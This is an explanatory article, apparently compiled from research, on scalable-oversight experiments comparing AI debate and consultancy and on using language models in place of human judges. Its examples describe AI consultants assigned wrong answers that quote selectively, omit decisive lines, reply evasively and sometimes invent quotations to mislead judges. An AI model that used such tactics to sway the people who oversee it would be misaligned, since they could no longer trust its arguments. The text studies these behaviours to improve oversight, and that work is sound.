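# Checking Model-Judge Results in AI Oversight Experiments with Small Samples of Human Judges

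## What oversight experiments measure and why models stand in for human judges

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that are more capable than the people who supervise them. Companies train language models partly on human feedback. People judge which of a model's answers are good, and training makes the model more likely to give similar answers. This works only if people can tell good answers from bad ones. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) point out that the feedback will have to stay accurate even once AI systems surpass human experts on important tasks.

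Researchers have proposed several procedures, or protocols, by which a weaker judge could get help from stronger AI systems before deciding. The best known is debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person picks one. The hope is that making a false claim is a poor strategy when an equally capable opponent can expose it. Oversight experiments test whether this holds with real judges. The experimenter gives a judge a question that the judge cannot answer reliably alone, lets stronger systems argue about it, and counts how often the judge answers correctly.

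The experimenter has to know the right answer to do the counting, although the experiment is meant to represent cases in which nobody does. Experimenters usually solve this by taking questions with known answers and handicapping the judge. Some studies hide from the judge a text that the AI systems can read, and others use a weaker language model as the judge. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) gave a calculator to the arguing systems but not to the judge.

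### Debate, consultancy and the two baselines

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) gave the AI systems a story and withheld it from the judge. The questions come from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset, and concern science-fiction stories of about 7,000 tokens (roughly 5,000 words).

In a debate, two copies of the same language model each defend one of two answers. They write simultaneously for three rounds, with at most 150 words each per round, and from the second round on, each can attack what the other has written. They may quote the story, and a program marks for the judge which quotations match the text. The judge then reads the whole transcript and chooses an answer.

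Consultancy uses only one AI system, the consultant. The experimenter assigns it the correct answer in half the cases and the wrong one in the rest, and the judge does not know which. A consultant may write 300 words a round, so the judge reads about as much as in a debate. The judge, or a model acting for the judge, can ask questions between rounds. Kenton and colleagues say consultancy simulates the worst case of training on human feedback, where the people giving feedback cannot tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

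Two baselines mark the ends of the scale. A naive judge sees only the question and the two answers. An expert judge sees the source material itself. With people as judges, Khan and colleagues reported these accuracies:

| Condition | What the judge sees | Human accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Naive baseline | Question and two answers | 60% |
| Consultancy | The same, plus one system's case for one answer | 78% |
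| Debate | The same, plus two systems' opposing cases | 88% |
| Expert baseline | The whole story | 89% |

Guessing would give 50%. The outer rows are less comparable with the middle ones than they appear in the table. Khan and colleagues ran the naive baseline on a separate batch of 24 questions, because their judges had already seen the 47 in the main test. They took the expert figure from the dataset's creators and expected it to be too low for their own questions, because they had kept only those that every annotator with unlimited reading time had answered correctly.

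### One question from start to verdict

One question is who Teena is and what part she plays in the first two chapters of a story. In both answers, she is the friend and neighbour of a boy called Eddie. In answer A, which is correct, she goes prospecting with him, they find no radioactivity, and they have lunch. In answer B, Eddie teaches her about isotopes during the hike.

Debater A opens by quoting lines in which the two search all morning and then eat their sandwiches. Debater B quotes another real passage from the story, in which Eddie explains how scientists make elements radioactive. In the second round, debater A points out that Eddie gives this explanation later, over dinner, and cites a question Teena's mother asks him there as evidence. Debater B replies that the hike was also a lesson, and in the last round makes only the weaker claim that Teena keeps learning throughout the story.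 The human judge, who has not read the story, concludes that the talk about isotopes happened at dinner and chooses A with 85% confidence, which is the correct answer according to the answer key.

A lone consultant defending B could have quoted the isotope passage and left out the dinner. Something similar happened with another question, about why nobody in a town has heard of a man named Haron Gorka. He is a visitor from another star system, but the consultant had to argue that he was using a false name. It quoted several puzzled residents and omitted a line that mentions his home near the star Canopus. The judge asked whether Gorka might be an interstellar visitor, got an evasive reply, and chose the wrong answer with 55% confidence.

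### Human accuracy, the protocol effect, and two kinds of verdict

For one transcript, let Y be 1 if the human verdict is correct and 0 if it is not. The Teena debate gives Y = 1 and the Gorka consultancy gives Y = 0. Y does not depend on the judges' confidence, so a hesitant mistake counts as much as a firm one.

Human accuracy, θ = E[Y], is the average of Y over all the transcripts a protocol would produce and all the people in the population of interest. The experiment includes only a sample of each. For consultancy, θ is the mean of two accuracies, one for consultants assigned the right answer and one for those assigned the wrong answer. The protocol effect δ is the difference in θ between two protocols. In Khan and colleagues' data, human accuracy was 88% for debate and 78% for consultancy, so the estimate of δ is 10 percentage points.

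F is the counterpart of Y for a model judge, a language model that gives the verdict in place of a person. If a model read the Teena transcript and chose the isotope answer, F would be 0 where Y is 1. Y and F are recorded for each transcript rather than each question, because two runs of the same debate can go differently. Both judges must therefore read the same text for the comparison to be fair. This is easy when the transcript is fixed in advance. But when a person has questioned the consultant along the way, a model that reads the transcript afterwards also sees the person's concerns in those questions.

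Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues doubt that accuracy is the right thing to measure. They imagine a protocol in which the AI system picks its own answer and the judge always believes it. Accuracy would be high because current models mostly pick the true answer, but the judge would provide no oversight. They also consider consultancy a weak comparison, because a judge who hears both sides can be expected to beat one who hears a single side that is wrong half the time. They propose comparing how much the judge believes a system that argues for the truth with how much the judge believes one that argues for a falsehood. If the judge gives the honest system's answer a probability of 0.8 and the dishonest system's answer 0.6, the score is log 0.8 − log 0.6, about 0.29. This is equivalent to scoring the judge in simultaneous debate between identical debaters, but not in consultancy.

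The criticism is a good reason not to overinterpret a large δ against consultancy. Human judges are still needed, because these probabilities also have to come from a judge, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues took theirs from a single language model.

### Correct labels and human verdicts

Model judges are common in the ordinary evaluation of AI systems, where they grade answers that no program can score. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) is a typical case. One of its model judges decides whether a system's formula matches the published one. To check the judges, five domain experts labelled a sample of the same items without seeing the judges' labels. Agreement between judges and experts fell within the range of agreement between experts. People supply the standard of correctness in such studies, because an expert's label is the best available evidence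 of the right answer.

In an oversight experiment, the right answer is already in the answer key and adds no cost. Human verdicts are expensive, but the experiment needs them, mistakes included, because it measures how often people go wrong under each protocol. A model judge that gets the Gorka question right where people get it wrong has judged the transcript more accurately than they did, which makes it a poor stand-in for them. A model judge that was never wrong would have F = 1 on every transcript and would carry no information about which debates mislead people.

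Attempts to improve model judges usually aim to make them more accurate. Khan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo on 569 samples from debates between humans. Training on the correct answers made it a more accurate judge, while training it to imitate the human judges' reasoning made it less accurate. This shows which training is better for an automated overseer, but not for a model that stands in for human judges, which should be evaluated by how closely its verdicts match theirs.

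### Why models replace people, and what is lost

Khan and colleagues' study shows how much time and money human judges can require. The team recruited 30 judges, gave them a week of training and a week of trial questions, and kept 21. Five weeks of preliminary experiments and four weeks of testing followed. The judges spent more than a thousand hours at $35 an hour and gave 6,476 verdicts, only 953 of them in the main test. Their wages came to more than $35,000, or more than $5 a verdict.

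People also remember what they have read. A judge who has seen a question cannot judge it again under another protocol, and Khan and colleagues also ruled out a second question about the same story. That left them with 200 usable questions for all their human experiments. Model judges don't remember earlier debates, so the same team could put 20 versions of its debaters through a tournament of 40 matches. Each match covered the same 291 questions twice, with the debaters swapping sides, which works out to more than 23,000 debates. Three different models judged them.

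In 2024, Kenton and colleagues used no human judges, citing lower cost and faster iteration. They covered nine tasks, including reading comprehension, mathematics, logic and questions about images, with 128 questions from each and about five million calls to language models. No study with paid human judges could have been that broad. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy throughout. Compared with having the judge answer without help, debate improved accuracy mainly where the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. Kenton and colleagues left human studies to future work, and they called it a key uncertainty whether people will be able to follow and judge the arguments of superhuman AI.

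Even teams that recruit people run most of their experiments with models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), for example, covers five experiments with 507 human participants and more than 40 experiments with models. The problem also arises in training. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which uses debate to produce training rewards, describes human labels as expensive and machine labels as brittle or exploitable.

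What the all-model design gives up is any direct measurement of θ. Write b for the average of F minus θ under a given protocol, so that b is the model judge's bias as an estimate of human accuracy. The effect measured with model judges is then

δ + b(debate) − b(consultancy).

If the model judge scores five points below people under both protocols, the errors cancel and the measured effect is correct. If it scores five points below people in debate but matches them in consultancy, a true ten-point advantage for debate will be measured as five, and collecting more model verdicts will not correct the error. One reason to expect uneven biases is that developers' fine-tuning may favour answering questions directly, as Kenton and colleagues suspect, which would make judging a debate unfamiliar to a model. A model's poor performance as a debate judge may then reflect its training and have little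 to do with how well people would judge.

### Three uses of model stand-ins

Behavioural scientists face the same choice when they let language models answer surveys or take part in experiments. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways of doing this, all of which have counterparts in oversight research.

In *validate then simulate*, the researcher checks in one setting that models respond much as people do, then uses models alone, without correction, in related settings. For example, a reader might treat Kenton and colleagues' results on eight other tasks as findings about people because of Khan and colleagues' human results on QuALITY. Hullman and colleagues accept this approach for exploration but not for confirming a hypothesis, because even small errors can distort an effect if they vary with the experimental condition.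 They cite a simulation in which model labels were 90% accurate but the resulting 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

*Simulate then validate* means testing many designs with models, then testing the promising ones with people. Khan and colleagues did this informally when they gave human judges the debater models that had performed well with model judges. Because the final results come from people, a misleading model wastes effort or leads researchers to miss a good protocol, but it does not make the reported human accuracy wrong.

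*Statistical calibration* uses both human and model verdicts in the final estimate. Suppose people and a model both judge the same 150 debates, and the model alone judges another 3,000. If people are right in 80% of the shared debates and the model in 70%, the simplest correction adds ten percentage points to the model's accuracy on the 3,000. Prediction-powered inference refines this correction by also setting how much weight the model's verdicts get. The model does not have to be accurate or unbiased for this to work, but the shared debates must come from the same population as the rest.

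## Do model judges and human judges give the same results?

Three studies have run the same protocols with people and with language models as judges. Their results match in some respects and differ in others, so it helps to separate four kinds of agreement:

- Verdict agreement: the person and the model choose the same answer after reading the same transcript, so Y = F.
- Accuracy agreement: people and models are right equally often under a protocol, so the model judge's bias b is zero.
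- Order agreement: the protocol that works better for people also comes out ahead with model judges.
- Effect agreement: the gap between two protocols is as wide with model judges as with people.

Judges who give the same verdict on every transcript also agree in the other three ways, but the reverse does not hold. Two judges who are each right about 70 debates out of 100 may give the same verdict on all 100 or on as few as 40. Effect agreement is possible without accuracy agreement, because biases that are equal under the two protocols do not change the accuracy gap between them. Order agreement requires the least, since the model's biases can change the size of that gap as long as they do not reverse it.

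### How the three studies worked

Khan and colleagues gave their model judges the same 47 questions that people saw in the main test. As a baseline, the models also answered these 47 questions without help, while people answered a separate set for theirs. The models judged another 400 questions that people did not.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had judges assess 121 claims about COVID-19, such as that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. In the debates, one copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o argued that the claim was true and another argued that it was false. Both cited web pages, and the judge could ask questions between rounds. The human judges came from Prolific, a platform that recruits paid study participants. Half held mainstream views of the pandemic, and half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made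 and that vaccines and masks did not work. The 68 human judges gave 448 verdicts in consultancy and 448 in debate.

The model judges were GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. GPT-4o also judged with persona prompts describing a real participant's age, politics and beliefs about COVID-19. Only model judges evaluated a second set of 184 claims, about climate change, so that set cannot show whether models and people agree. On both topics, the models did better with a consultant who was right and much worse with one who was wrong, and debate gave steadier results.

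In the human part of this study, all 68 judges did consultancy first. Rahman and colleagues then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were thus more practised and possibly more careful, which may have widened debate's lead among people. They did not know much more about the claims, since their accuracy before any help was 63%, compared with 61% in consultancy.

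*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, from October 2026, is the most recent of the three. It uses 100 pairs of statements about ten developments in science and technology that few people know well, such as nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. Its advantage over the judges was general knowledge and ability, not access to a hidden text. Judges chose a statement before the debate and again after it, and each person judged only one debate. The team analysed 507 human verdicts and more than 75,000 model verdicts.

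### Debate against consultancy

Both human and model judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy in all three studies. The table gives their accuracy after each protocol in per cent, and debate's lead in percentage points.

| Study | Model judge | People: debate / consultancy | Models: debate / consultancy | Lead with people | Lead with models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | Mainly GPT-4-Turbo | 88 / 78 | 76 / 54 | 10 | 22 |
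| Rahman and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 70 / 60 | 71 / 52 | 10 | 19 |
| *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* | Claude Sonnet 4 | 58 / 49 | 79 / 77 | 9 | 2 |

The two older studies give good evidence that human and model judges rank the protocols in the same order. Khan and colleagues found that debate had a significant lead among human judges (p = 0.001 when the judge read a finished transcript), and on the 400 extra questions debate beat consultancy with every model judge they tried. Rahman and colleagues also found debate ahead with every type of judge. The 2026 study adds little evidence because only 92 people judged its debates and 80 judged its consultancies. If the verdicts are independent, the 95% interval for debate's nine-point lead among people runs from about −6 to +24 points. Debate's two-point lead with Claude Sonnet 4 as judge is also indistinguishable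 from zero.

Effect agreement looks much worse. In Khan and colleagues' data, the model judge scored 12 points below people in debate and 24 points below in consultancy. With the formula from the previous section, the measured effect is 10 − 12 + 24 = 22 points, more than twice the human figure. Qwen2.5-7B matched people in debate but scored eight points below them in consultancy, so its measured effect was nearly twice the human figure.

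Both distortions come mostly from consultancy, and a likely reason is that the models believed the consultant too readily. The consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always accepted its answer would score exactly 50%. The two models scored 54% and 52%. Pure guessing would also give about 50%, but it would not explain why the accuracy of Rahman and colleagues' model judges rose when the consultant was right and fell when it was wrong.

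In the 2026 study, the model judge showed a smaller lead than people did, so the evidence does not support halving every model-judge effect to estimate the human one. The effect sizes are also uncertain. With 47 questions, the model judge's accuracy in debate in Khan and colleagues' study has a standard error of about six points. The 12-point difference between the human and model effects has a standard error of roughly nine points, ignoring the pairing of questions, so their data alone do not rule out equal effects.

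Another comparison in the same study gave the same effect for human and model judges. Debate raised scores by 28 points over judging without help, from 60% to 88% for people and from 48% to 76% for the model. The match may be partly luck, because the people without help answered different questions. Still, the example shows that a model judge can match human judges on one protocol effect and be off by a factor of two on another.

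Khan and colleagues also tested a version of debate in which the judge comments between rounds. Human judges were exactly as accurate with this version as with ordinary debate. On the 400 extra questions, where GPT-4-Turbo made the comments, this version lowered model judges' accuracy. An experimenter with only the model results would have concluded that the comments make judges less accurate.

### Accuracy before and after a debate

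The 2026 study compares each judge's accuracy before and after reading a debate. The table covers human judges and all eight model judges. The models received no special instructions about what to believe. The p-values are corrected for multiple testing.

| Judge | Before debate (%) | After debate (%) | Change (points) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (92) | 41.30 | 57.61 | +16.3 | 0.028 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85 | 90.40 | +5.6 | 0.044 |
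| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93 | 95.96 | +3.0 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84 | 91.33 | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.36 | 84.85 | −1.5 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26 | 78.95 | −6.3 | 0.068 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.20 | 58.60 | −9.6 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.40 | 62.80 | −11.6 | 0.17 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.30 | 47.50 | −24.8 | < 0.01 |

Debate helps some model judges and hurts others. A team that used only GPT-5.2 as a judge would have reported that debate helps, while a team that used only Gemma would have reported serious harm. The five larger models' final accuracy was also 21 to 38 points higher than people's. Qwen2.5-7B finished within a point of people, but its accuracy had fallen while theirs had risen.

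Consultancy did not improve accuracy for the human judges or the model judge, but only the humans became more confident. Human accuracy went from 51% to 49%, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. The accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4, the only model judge in consultancy, fell from 84% to 77%, and its confidence fell slightly.

The human gain of 16 points may be too high. Two further groups read debates from the same set and gave a verdict before discussing it with anyone. Their accuracy rose by 11 points (127 people) and 4 points (105 people). Across all three groups (324 people), accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, so about 10 points is a better estimate than 16. The range from 4 to 16 points also shows how much results can vary between groups of about a hundred people.

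The study has other limitations. All participants were Prolific users whose first language was English. The team recruited about 690 people and kept 507 after dropping those who failed an attention check or finished too quickly. It also removed some answers at random to balance people with true and false beliefs about the topic. The balance was still imperfect, since 32 of the 80 people in consultancy held a false belief, compared with 45 of the 92 in debate. The team wrote the statements, and no domain expert checked them.

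### Mixed panels of people and models

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* also had each of 105 human judges read a debate and then discuss it in writing with two model judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. The experimenters had told one model to hold a true general belief about the topic and the other to hold a false one.

Among people, accuracy went from 50% before the debate to 54% after it and 57% after the discussion, but none of these changes was statistically significant. The models gained more from the debate but lost most of that gain in the discussion. Models with the true belief went from 84% to 99% and back to 88%, and models with the false belief went from 22% to 33% and back to 24%. Discussion did not help all-human panels either, and their accuracy stayed at about 62–63%. A mixed panel therefore offers no evident advantage so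 far, and its final verdicts are a poor guide to what people would have decided alone, because the models' arguments may have influenced the human members.

### Agreement on individual verdicts

Rahman and colleagues are the only ones of the three teams to report how often people and models gave the same verdict. They ran each claim that a person had judged again with a GPT-4o judge under the same protocol:

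| Protocol | Without persona | With persona |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 52.2% | 64.7% |
| Debate | 67.9% | 66.1% |

They compared these figures with 50%, the rate for coin flips, which makes the agreement in debate look better than it is. Two judges who are each right about 70% of the time will often agree because both are usually right. People were right in 70.1% of debates and GPT-4o without a persona in 69.8%. If their mistakes were independent, they would still agree in about 58% of debates (0.701 × 0.698 + 0.299 × 0.302). The observed rate is ten points higher than that.

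The verdict correlation ρ, which is the correlation between Y and F across transcripts, allows for this. It can be worked out from the figures above:

ρ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (2 × s(Y) × s(F)),

where s(Y) and s(F) are the standard deviations of the two verdicts. For an accuracy of 70% the standard deviation is √(0.7 × 0.3), about 0.46. The result is a ρ of roughly 0.24, where 0 would mean unrelated mistakes and 1 would mean identical verdicts. GPT-4o and people had almost the same accuracy in debate, yet they often went wrong on different claims.

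With a persona, GPT-4o became more accurate in debate, at 77–79%, but its agreement with human judges did not rise. The same calculation gives a ρ of about 0.13. With 448 verdicts the drop could be chance, but nothing suggests that the persona made GPT-4o's debate verdicts more like human judges' verdicts. In consultancy, the persona raised agreement from 52%, which is about what two unrelated judges would reach, to 65%, which is clearly higher.

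These figures probably understate verdict agreement as defined here. The judges asked their own questions, so in each repeat the model judged a new transcript of an argument about the same claim, and some disagreements will have come from differences between the transcripts. It would also help to know how often two people agree about the same transcript, because 68% may be close to the most that any judge could achieve.

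Khan and colleagues have indirect evidence that people and models find different arguments persuasive. They used model judges' verdicts to give each debater a chess-style rating. GPT-4-Turbo got 141, Claude 2.1 got 79 and GPT-3.5 got −60. By these ratings, Claude 2.1 should win about 69% of debates against GPT-3.5. But when people gave 519 verdicts on debates and consultancies by these two weaker systems, the results were very similar for both.

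### Why the two kinds of judge differ

Prior knowledge explains much of why debate helps some judges more than others. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, the model judge did no better than guessing without help, and debate gave it facts from the hidden story. In the 2026 study, most of the answers were probably in the models' training data, so debate gave them little new information. Many of the human judges did not know the answers, so they could still learn from the debate.

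A lack of room for improvement cannot explain why some models got worse. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 both began at about 85% accuracy, but Claude Sonnet 4 lost six points while GPT-5.2 gained almost six. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell because debates led it to abandon a correct answer 9% of the time and to correct a wrong one less than 3% of the time.

The 2026 team tried to remove the difference in knowledge by instructing models to hold a general belief, such as that no one has built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Half of the model judges got a true belief and half a false one. This lowered their accuracy before debate to about 50%, close to that of people. Gemini 2.5 Pro then rose from 50% to 60% and GPT-4o from 54% to 61%, which resembles the human result. The resemblance disappears when the judges are separated by belief:

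| Judge | True belief: before → after (%) | False belief: before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 62 → 70 | 20 → 44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97 → 100 | 4 → 20 |
| GPT-4o | 90 → 95 | 18 → 27 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86 → 99 | 17 → 6 |

Instructing a model to hold a belief is a weak substitute for using a judge who really holds it. People held their beliefs loosely, and many changed their minds, whereas the models applied the instructed belief to almost every question and mostly kept to it. This may be partly because the prompt told them to answer from the assigned perspective, though it also told them to revise that perspective for sufficiently strong reasons.

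People's real beliefs also change the effect. In Rahman and colleagues' study, debate's lead over consultancy was 15 points for people with mainstream views and 5 points for sceptics, though the 5-point lead was not significant. A model judge that perfectly matched one of these groups would still give the wrong result for the other.

Small models are also sensitive to the order of the arguments. In the 2026 study, Llama-3.1-8B was right in 83% of debates when the case for the correct answer came first and 42% when it came second. Gemma-3-4B was right in 68% and 27%. Khan and colleagues found the strongest order effects in their weakest judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo, while GPT-4-Turbo was about as sensitive to order as people were. Experimenters usually present each debate both ways and average the results. This removes the advantage that the order gives one side, but it cannot recover the information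 the judge ignored. A model that always chose the first speaker would score exactly 50% whatever the debaters wrote.

The 2026 team suggests that debate works best when the judge is moderately weaker than the debaters. This would mean that Claude Sonnet 4 was too close to Claude Opus 4.5 to benefit, and the small models were too weak to follow the debates. The team calls this explanation tentative, and it fits the human results badly, because people gained the most even though the gap in ability between them and the debaters was presumably the largest. A single scale of ability that runs from Gemma to Claude does not seem to measure what allows people to benefit from a debate.

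### Would stronger or better-prompted judges close the gap?

Newer or better-prompted model judges would plausibly agree more closely with human judges. Khan and colleagues' main model judge dates from 2023, and their more capable judges were more accurate in debate. Taking the majority of several GPT-4-Turbo verdicts added four points in debate, and showing it four solved examples added about six. Together these might remove most of the 12-point deficit, if the gains add up. The judge also accepted invented quotations as readily as real ones until the prompt explained more clearly which quotations a program had verified. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no order effects, and GPT-5.2 gained from debate as people did. Much of the disagreement in older results could therefore come from errors that newer models no longer make.

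However, the improvements varied by protocol. Khan and colleagues found that stronger models were hardly better in consultancy, and that majority voting over model verdicts lowered accuracy there by up to half a point. Pooling the verdicts of several people raised accuracy under every protocol. If a better model judge gained ten points in debate and none in consultancy, its accuracy in debate would almost match that of people, but debate's lead over consultancy would grow from 22 points to 32, even further from the 10-point lead with human judges.

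Model judges can also be more accurate than people. On the questions in the 2026 study, Gemini 3 Flash reached 96% accuracy and people reached 58%. A still stronger judge would make even fewer mistakes, so it could share fewer of them with people. Rahman and colleagues' personas raised accuracy in debate by about eight points without raising agreement.

Prompts designed to make a model judge like a human are more promising than prompts designed to make it more accurate. The best evidence is a rise in agreement from 52% to 65% in consultancy, but that result comes from one model and one topic, and the same prompts did not improve agreement in debate. A direct test with current models would be cheap because the data from the 2026 study are public. People and models in that study judged debates from the same set of 200, so anyone could give those debates to a newer model and compare its verdicts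 with the human ones.

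## Screening many protocols with model judges and confirming a few with people

Human and model judges have mostly agreed on which of two protocols works better, even where they disagreed on the size of the difference. Screening relies mainly on agreement about which protocol is better. An experimenter runs many protocols with model judges, keeps the few that look best, and measures human accuracy only for those.

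### The two stages, step by step

Suppose a team has 20 versions of debate that differ in the number of rounds, the word limits and how the debaters prepare their arguments, but it can pay people to judge only four. The first three steps below use only model judges, and people first take part at step 5.

1. Write down every protocol that the model judges will see, including the baseline. Without such a list, versions that fail early tend to drop out of the record, and readers cannot tell whether the winner beat five rivals or fifty.
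2. Run all the protocols with model judges on the same questions, so that no protocol gains from an easier set.
3. Fix the selection rule before looking at the results. It could be "the four protocols with the highest accuracy, averaged over three model judges".
4. Write down the human hypotheses: which protocols the team will compare, how many verdicts it will collect, and which statistical test will decide.
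5. Have people judge the four survivors on questions that played no part in the screening.
6. Report the model results for all 20 protocols alongside the human results for the four.

Model runs can also reveal faults in a protocol before anyone pays human judges. Language models often concede when they have to defend a wrong answer. When Khan and colleagues reworded a small part of their consultant prompt, they found concessions on a further 3% of questions. Judges easily get such questions right, so a protocol in which the dishonest side concedes would rank high on accuracy without helping the judge. Khan and colleagues therefore advise ranking debaters by how often they persuade the judge.

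Simulated participants can also expose unclear instructions. *UNEXPECTEDPARROTS* (Hazra, Clark and colleagues, 2026) uses them to find survey questions that readers would interpret in different ways, so that the researcher can reword the questions before recruiting people. The simulated answers do not have to match human ones for this, because a question with several incompatible readings is faulty whether a person or a model came up with them.

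A selection rule should also cover disagreement between model judges. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) had five model judges score two small language models that coach dental hygiene students. They accepted a winner only if all the locally run judges that had passed earlier checks, and at least one commercial judge, found a clear difference in the same direction, and no judge opposed it. One coach led in 29 of 35 comparisons, but neither met this rule on any measure, and the team described its choice as a "lean". They planned a final stage with human experts but have not carried it out. They note that model judges that share a bias can agree and still be wrong.

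### How Khan and colleagues staged their study

The best real example of this design is the order of work in Khan and colleagues' study, although they screened debaters more than protocols. They built 20 debaters from four language models using two methods. In one, the debater writes several arguments and another model picks the most persuasive. In the other, a model criticises a draft and the debater rewrites it. A tournament with GPT-4-Turbo as judge then ranked the debaters by how often they won, whether or not they were defending the correct answer. On 400 separate questions, with each debater arguing against a copy of itself, the team confirmed that the model judge was more accurate when the debaters were higher-ranked.

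Promising debaters then went to people in seven small batches over five weeks, followed by the final test and two further experiments:

| Start | Human verdicts | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 9 Nov 2023 | 567 | First trial of the set-up with people |
| 15 Nov | 152 | Newer debater model, best of four arguments |
| 16 Nov | 170 | Prompt that encourages more conflict between debaters |
| 24 Nov | 336 | Debaters that rewrite after criticism |
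| 30 Nov | 578 | Short against long arguments |
| 7 Dec | 318 | Equal reading length in debate and consultancy |
| 12 Dec | 241 | Judge asks questions between rounds |
| 20 Dec | 953 | Final test, 47 questions per judge |
| 10 Jan 2024 | 480 | Baseline without any transcript |
| 12 Jan | 519 | Two debaters with low ratings from model judges |

The seven batches were a second screen, with people as judges. In the sixth, for example, the team checked whether debate won only because its transcripts were longer. Earlier human verdicts had helped shape the design, so the final test needed questions that nobody had yet judged. It used such questions, which protected against a result that depended on a lucky set. But the judges were the same 21 people, who by then had weeks of practice, so the test does not show how well beginners would have done.

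Debate beat consultancy in every experiment that included both, and human accuracy in ordinary debate stayed between 86% and 92% throughout, so the final result did not depend on one lucky batch.

More persuasive debaters made the model judge more accurate, because they gained more when arguing for the correct answer than for the wrong one, but more persuasive consultants made it less accurate. Choosing the most persuasive system therefore gives a strong version of debate but a version of consultancy that is especially likely to mislead the judge. That choice suits a study of worst cases, but a team looking for the best form of consultancy would have to rank systems by accuracy and check for concessions separately.

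### What a screen finds and what it misses

The effect correlation r measures how well a screen can work. It is the correlation, across protocols, between the effect measured with model judges and the effect on people. If r is 1, model judges and people rank the protocols in the same order, and if r is 0, the screen is no better than picking protocols at random.

Suppose the human effects of the 20 protocols follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation σ of 5 points. The expected human effect of the protocol that model judges rank first is then

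r × σ × κ

points above the average protocol, where κ is the expected maximum of 20 draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.87. With r = 0.5 this is 0.5 × 5 × 1.87, or about 4.7 points. The protocol that is truly best for people is expected to be 5 × 1.87, or about 9.3 points, above the average. The same assumptions give the value of other ways of choosing:

| How the team chooses | Expected human effect above average (points) |
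|---|---|
| One protocol at random | 0 |
| The model judges' first choice | 4.7 |
| Four at random, then the best of them with people | 5.1 |
| The model judges' top four, then the best of them with people | 8.0 |
| The true best of all 20 | 9.3 |

The two rows with human tests assume that people's accuracy can be measured exactly, so real gains would be smaller. Even so, the comparison supports testing several protocols with people. Using the models' top-ranked protocol without a human test gains slightly less than testing four random protocols with people. Testing the models' top four with people achieves most of the possible gain.

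If the screen passes a bad protocol, it only wastes some human verdicts, but if it drops a good one, no one learns how that protocol would have done with people. In the example with r = 0.5, the best protocol misses the top four and is dropped slightly less than half the time.

In Khan and colleagues' data, model judges did worse with the version of debate in which the judge comments between rounds, but people did not. A strict screen would have dropped that version, and the human results would not have supported the decision. The team also tested two debaters with low ratings with human judges. Human accuracy in debate was lower with these two than in any experiment with the stronger debaters, which confirmed the model judges' lower ratings.

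The team had picked these debaters for their low ratings, so the check did not cover those that only just missed selection. A better check is to have people judge a few rejected protocols drawn at random. If people judge three of 16 rejected protocols, the average for those three is an unbiased estimate of the average human effect among all 16. Subtracting it from the average for the protocols that passed the screen shows how much the screen helped. In the example, the protocols that passed should average 3.3 points above the overall mean and the rejected ones 0.8 points below it, a gap of about four points.

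A single study could hardly measure that gap, because protocols differ so much that an estimate from three of them would have a standard error of about 2.5 points, even with unlimited human verdicts. The check becomes more useful when several studies pool their results. If the best protocol is among the 16, the check will usually miss it, since three random draws will include it only 19% of the time.

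Random checks also make it possible to estimate r, provided that each rejected protocol people test is weighted to represent about five rejected protocols. Without that weighting, the estimate would be based mostly on protocols that the models rated highly. The estimate will still be rough. Even if people judged all 20 protocols and r came out at 0.5, its 95% interval would run from about 0.07 to 0.77. No one has a good estimate of r for oversight protocols, because the studies that used both kinds of judge compared only a handful of protocols each.

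More model verdicts raise r only up to a limit, because sampling error causes only part of the disagreement and the rest comes from the models' own preferences. Suppose that the limit is 0.8 and that the model effects also have a standard deviation of 5 points. At 76% accuracy, sampling error would reduce r to about 0.5 with 47 questions and about 0.74 with 400. These figures assume that the errors are independent across protocols, and using the same questions for all protocols should help.

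### Selection bias and fresh questions

A protocol can rank first because it is good, because the questions happened to favor it, or because it suits the model judge in particular. Usually all three contribute, so the first-ranked protocol's measured advantage is too large on average. Statisticians call this selection bias the winner's curse. If the model effects in the example have the same spread as the human ones, the first-ranked protocol will appear to be 9.3 points above average with model judges but will be 4.7 points above average with people.

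Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the same problem in systems that repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep the version with the best score. When the systems chose a version using 16 test questions, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 questions not used for selection. With 256 test questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

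For a single choice among K candidates, the expected overstatement is

e² / √(s² + e²) × κ,

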